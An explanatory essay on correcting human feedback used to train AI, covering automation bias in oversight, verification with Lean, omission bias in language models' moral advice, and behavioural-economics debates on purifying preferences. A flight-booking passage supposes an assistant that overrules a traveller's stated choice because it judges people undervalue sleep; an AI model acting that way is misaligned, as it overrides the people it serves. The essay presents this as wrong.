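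These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

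If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent automation bias, being aware of it is a weak defence. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That should help to the extent that they check independently, but automation bias affects teams too.

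Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then give false assurance. Agencies can use a safeguard that doesn't work to justify adopting faulty systems, and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

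For example, an agency might refuse to use a system that wrongly rejects 5% of benefit claims, but accept it if a clerk reviews every rejection. If the clerk catches one in five of the wrongful rejections, the system still wrongly rejects 4% of claims. The review helps a few claimants, but it also leads the agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have refused.

If an agency would use a system anyway, an imperfect human check is better than none, and claimants need a person to appeal to. But Green proposes requiring the agency to show, before it adopts a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that there is evidence people can oversee it as planned. A rule that only required human approval would be easier to satisfy, and every silent approval at the company He and colleagues studied would have met it.

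### Sending people the uncertain cases

Developers can save attention by having an AI send people only the cases it is unsure about, as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checkers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong. Checking each answer for one minute takes about 167 hours. If the AI flags the 1,000 answers it is least sure of, people can spend ten minutes on each in the same time. If those 1,000 include 140 of the 200 errors, then errors make up 14% of what people see instead of 2%, which should also make people less likely to miss them.

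The other 60 errors are in the 9,000 answers that nobody reads. The AI was confident in these wrong answers, and the errors may well share a cause. Checking 300 of the unflagged answers at random would find about two errors on average. That is enough to give a warning if the AI's confidence became much less reliable, but not enough to find most of the errors. The method also depends on the AI being unsure about the answers that are likely to be wrong, which was a problem in the trials by Xu and colleagues.

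### Letting a machine check the proof

A mechanical check can cover every case without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. Programmers run automatic tests on their code, and mathematicians can go further with Lean, a computer language for writing proofs. A small program checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the previous ones and from the accepted axioms. If the proof passes, nobody needs to read it to know that it is valid.

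In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI cautioned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, checking them all would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. If Lean had verified every proof and an expert needed only an hour to check what each one proved, the total would fall to 722 hours.

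That hour is still necessary because Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, which may not match the manuscript's claim. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean would therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although this is false for ordinary subtraction. A statement can also include conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes a proof of it valid but worthless. An expert has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and judge separately whether the result is new or interesting.

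Developers can divide some judgements about AI answers in the same way. A program could compare the dose in every answer about fever medicine with an official table, leaving the parent to judge only the tone and clarity. Someone would still have to choose the right table, make sure the program uses the child's weight where the table calls for it, and decide what the program should do when an answer gives no dose. A mistake in any of these steps would affect every answer, so they deserve far more than a minute of attention.

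## Who decides which judgements count as errors?

A dosing table can show that a parent voted for the wrong dose of fever medicine, but many moral questions have no such reference to check against. Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but has side effects that kill 5 in every 10,000. A parent compares two AI answers, one favouring vaccination and the other waiting, and votes for waiting. The parent understands the figures but thinks it worse to cause a child's death than to fail to prevent one.

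Many psychologists would call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In this case, waiting doubles the child's risk of death. Other people see the distinction between acting and not acting as a moral principle. Most of us think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, even though more people die if the surgeon refuses. The principle seems weaker for the vaccine, because the same child bears both risks, so nobody is sacrificed for someone else. But that is also a moral argument, and a developer who discounts the parent's vote is taking a moral position. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no record of the parent's behaviour could settle whether the vote reflects a bias or a moral principle.

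### Omission bias in language models

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models' advice with people's judgements. Their first study put 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than people. In the others, such as whether to report wrongdoing, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found the same preference for inaction. The last of these used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

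Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Suppose a model answers yes to "Should I report my colleague?" 10% of the time, and yes to "Should I keep quiet?" 50% of the time. It then recommends reporting 10% of the time with the first wording and 50% with the second. The 40-point gap comes from the wording alone, and nobody would defend it as a principle. Averaging the two figures removes the effect of the wording and gives a reporting rate of 30%. Whether 30% is too low depends on how much worse it is to cause harm than to allow it.

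The fourth study compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1 to look for the source of these tendencies (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both tendencies strongly, but the version without fine-tuning and the one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not.

If favouring inaction is an error, chatbot training made the model's moral advice worse and developers should correct for it. But the training may instead have taught the model a principle that people hold, perhaps in an exaggerated form. Caution might also suit an adviser that has heard only one side of a story, since a false accusation is hard to take back. The experiments show how far the models differ from people, but not which of them is closer to being right. The paper, as quoted by 404 Media, concludes that the intuitions of laypeople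 and of the researchers who develop these models "can be a bad guide to moral AI". If so, developers still need a better way to decide which judgements are errors.

The chatbots in the first study date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Small changes in how a question is presented can also affect the results of tests like these. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

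### Purified preferences

Economists face a similar problem when they measure how well off people are. The traditional approach counts people as better off when they get what they prefer, but this works only if their preferences don't depend on irrelevant details. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. The median value was $3.12 among students who could choose between a mug and money, and $7.12 among students who were given the mug and could then sell it. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but an economist can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

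Many behavioural economists respond with preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging", describe the standard as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is close to the idealised values that some philosophers propose as a target for AI, though economists mostly apply it to everyday choices such as food and pensions. Horter and colleagues also try to purify preferences when they lower β for biased votes.

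Infante and colleagues object that purification treats people as rational agents trapped inside psychological shells. Their example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much the fruit would benefit his health. But reasoning alone doesn't settle how to weigh pleasure against health, and he still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently. If he acts on that feeling, he makes no error of reasoning. Removing Joe's limitations therefore need not reveal a fixed preference that he had all along.

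This objection is strong where the considerations are hard to compare, but it leaves plenty of room for correction. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than necessary for the same electricity. The wrong dose of fever medicine is a similar mistake, while the parent's liking for a warm tone is more like the cake example.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. An economist can ask which preferences would be coherent without claiming that some part of the person already holds them. This makes purification less mysterious, but it doesn't determine a price for the mug, because someone could consistently value it at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

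### Using only the choices that agree

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to do without purified preferences. Under their rule, option x is better for a person than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the framing. If the person chooses x in one setting and y in another, the rule leaves the two unranked.

Suppose one person held both of the students' valuations of the mug, $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. Offered $2, they would prefer the mug in both settings, so the rule ranks the mug above $2. Offered $10, they would take the money in both, so the rule ranks $10 above the mug. Offered $5, they would take the money when choosing but keep the mug when selling, so the rule gives no answer. An AI shopping assistant that followed the rule could safely buy the mug at $2 and refuse it at $10, but it would need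 to ask about any price between $3.12 and $7.12.

The rule doesn't go beyond what choices can show, but it has two weaknesses. As an economist studies more settings, more conflicts appear and the rule can rank fewer options. The rule also treats a mistake that someone makes in every setting as a preference. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allowed economists to discard choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options.

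Deciding which choices to discard can reopen the original dispute. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers picked a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. They knew what apples and chocolate bars were like, so they hadn't misunderstood the options. An economist who discards the afternoon choices is assuming that hunger distorts judgement, when it might remind people what being hungry is like.

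*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main approaches use different assumptions to infer what is good for people from what they choose. Some assume that what is good for a person can't depend on context, while others assume consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to the person's own choices. An AI developer must also decide which assumption to use when a judge's votes change with the wording of the question.

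Infante and colleagues suggest the more modest description that analysts often regularise the data. An economist whose model gives every worker one home has to pick an address for people with two, but doesn't claim to have found their true home. A reward model similarly gives each answer a single number, even if people's votes support no consistent ranking. Developers may need that number, but they shouldn't treat it as a discovery about what people really want.

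### Asking people which choices were mistakes

A researcher could show people the conflicts between their choices and let them decide what counts as a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself in the 1950s. The table shows the two pairs of gambles he considered, as prizes in a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
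| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But tickets 12–100 pay the same under gambles 1 and 2, and the same under gambles 3 and 4, so they seem irrelevant to either choice. On the remaining tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4. Savage concluded that his preferences conflicted, switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

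He could have removed the conflict just as well by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Someone else might keep both original choices, because a guaranteed fortune is worth more to them than an almost guaranteed one.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, turned Savage's exercise into an experiment. They explained six rules of rational choice to subjects, using coloured circles instead of formulas. One was transitivity, which says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Subjects who accepted a rule agreed to have it determine some of their choices, for real money. They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them any conflicts and let them change their lottery choices, give up the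 rule, do both or do nothing.

People accepted the rules about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered reversed rules, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity example. People accepted these only about 10% of the time. When people had broken a rule they accepted, they changed their lottery choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases they left the conflict as it was.

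The 47% is good evidence that people regard some of their own inconsistencies as mistakes. But accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it, and many who saw a conflict chose to leave it unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against concluding that violations of these rules are mistakes in general.

The result also depends on the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to test whether people were more likely to revise their choices after breaking a normal rule than after breaking its reversed version. This was clearly true for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues found no such pattern for independence, the rule most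 closely connected with Savage's gambles. They also cite experiments in which people kept breaking independence after hearing Savage's argument.

Bayle and colleagues suspect that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules. If so, a fuller explanation might lead to more revisions. But people may instead understand independence and reject it, in which case a fuller explanation would only put more pressure on them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that both existing ways of running these tests involve some "education" or "preaching".

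The reversed rules don't remove this worry, because people who reject an obviously bad rule may still accept a plausible argument for a debatable one. A better check would be to argue in both directions. Suppose that 60 of 100 parents who voted for waiting switch after reading a case for the vaccine, and 55 of 100 who voted for the vaccine switch after reading a case for waiting. The switches would then mostly show that the arguments were persuasive. Now suppose the dispute were about a dose, and 95 parents switched to the right answer after seeing the table, while only 3 could be argued out of it. It would then be much safer to call the original votes mistakes.

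### Following intentions instead of instructions

Horter and colleagues cite another 2026 study led by Horter, which found that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to act on the intent behind their words rather than the literal request. This supports some correction of what people say, but it doesn't justify a machine replacing what they intend.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight, and the cheapest has a 14-hour overnight layover. The assistant can reasonably guess that the traveller wasn't thinking of such flights and ask before booking. If the traveller says the saving is worth it, the instruction matches the traveller's intention. An assistant that then booked a more expensive flight anyway, because it judged that people undervalue sleep, would be overruling the traveller.

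The same distinction applies to votes. The parent who chose the wrong dose meant to choose safe advice, so correcting the dose serves the parent's own aim. The parent who voted against the vaccine may have voted exactly as they intended. A developer who reverses that vote has to defend the change as a moral judgement, not as the correction of a mistake.

Infante and colleagues make a related point about paternalism. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrules a real desire for something the child enjoys. The parent may be right, but the child hasn't made a mistake. If policymakers describe every choice they want to change as a mistake, they can seem to be helping people get what they want when they are acting as guardians.

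### Corrections that people can refuse

A developer can reduce the risk of paternalism by showing people a proposed correction and letting them reject it. The philosophers Hausman and Welch, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish rational persuasion from shaping, which exploits flaws in people's decision-making to steer them. Showing the parent a dosing table is rational persuasion, while placing the correct answer on the right because people tend to favour that side would be shaping. Secretly lowering β takes away most of the effect of the parent's vote without influencing the parent at all.

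Infante and colleagues think this distinction also relies on an inner rational agent, because no real person decides free of psychological influences. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a parent can examine a dosing table and disagree with it but can't disagree with a layout whose effect they haven't noticed.

Asking also has a drawback, and it works only if people reject bad corrections. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 votes as mistaken and is right about 700 of them by the voters' own standards. In the last two rows of the table, people accept 90% of the good corrections.

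| What the developer does | Mistaken votes left in place | Sound votes overruled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every vote alone | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Corrects all 1,000 without asking | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Asks, and people accept 20% of bad corrections | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Asks, and people accept 80% of bad corrections | 70 | 240 | 310 |

At 30 seconds each, the questions would take just over eight hours. That time is worthwhile if people judge the corrections critically, but if they accept almost anything, the developer ends up with slightly more errors than if it had not asked, and a misleading record of consent. There is some reason to fear this, because some workers in Wu's experiment defended votes they had never cast. A developer could measure the problem by occasionally proposing a correction known to be wrong, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck offered reversed rules.

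Leaving every vote alone isn't neutral either. Thaler and Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, so its director can't avoid influencing what people eat. A developer who knows that judges overlook wrong doses and trains on their votes anyway is choosing to copy their error, and the trained model may repeat it to millions of people. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama versions suggests training can even add a tendency the original model lacked. But Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

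People have the strongest claim to refuse correction when a decision mainly affects themselves, as with the overnight flight. A judge's vote is different because it helps determine what a model tells other people. A parent who insists on the wrong dose after seeing the table may keep that opinion, but other children's safety is a good reason not to train the model on it.

The vaccine case is harder, because parents who reject the correction are not confused and the model will also advise families who disagree with them. A developer can at least make the model give the same advice whether someone asks about vaccinating or about waiting, and have it state both risks plainly. Those families have as much standing as the developer to decide how much extra weight to give to harm caused by acting. If the model needs a default answer, the developer should publish it with the reasons, so that people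 can see which judgements it has treated as errors and can object.
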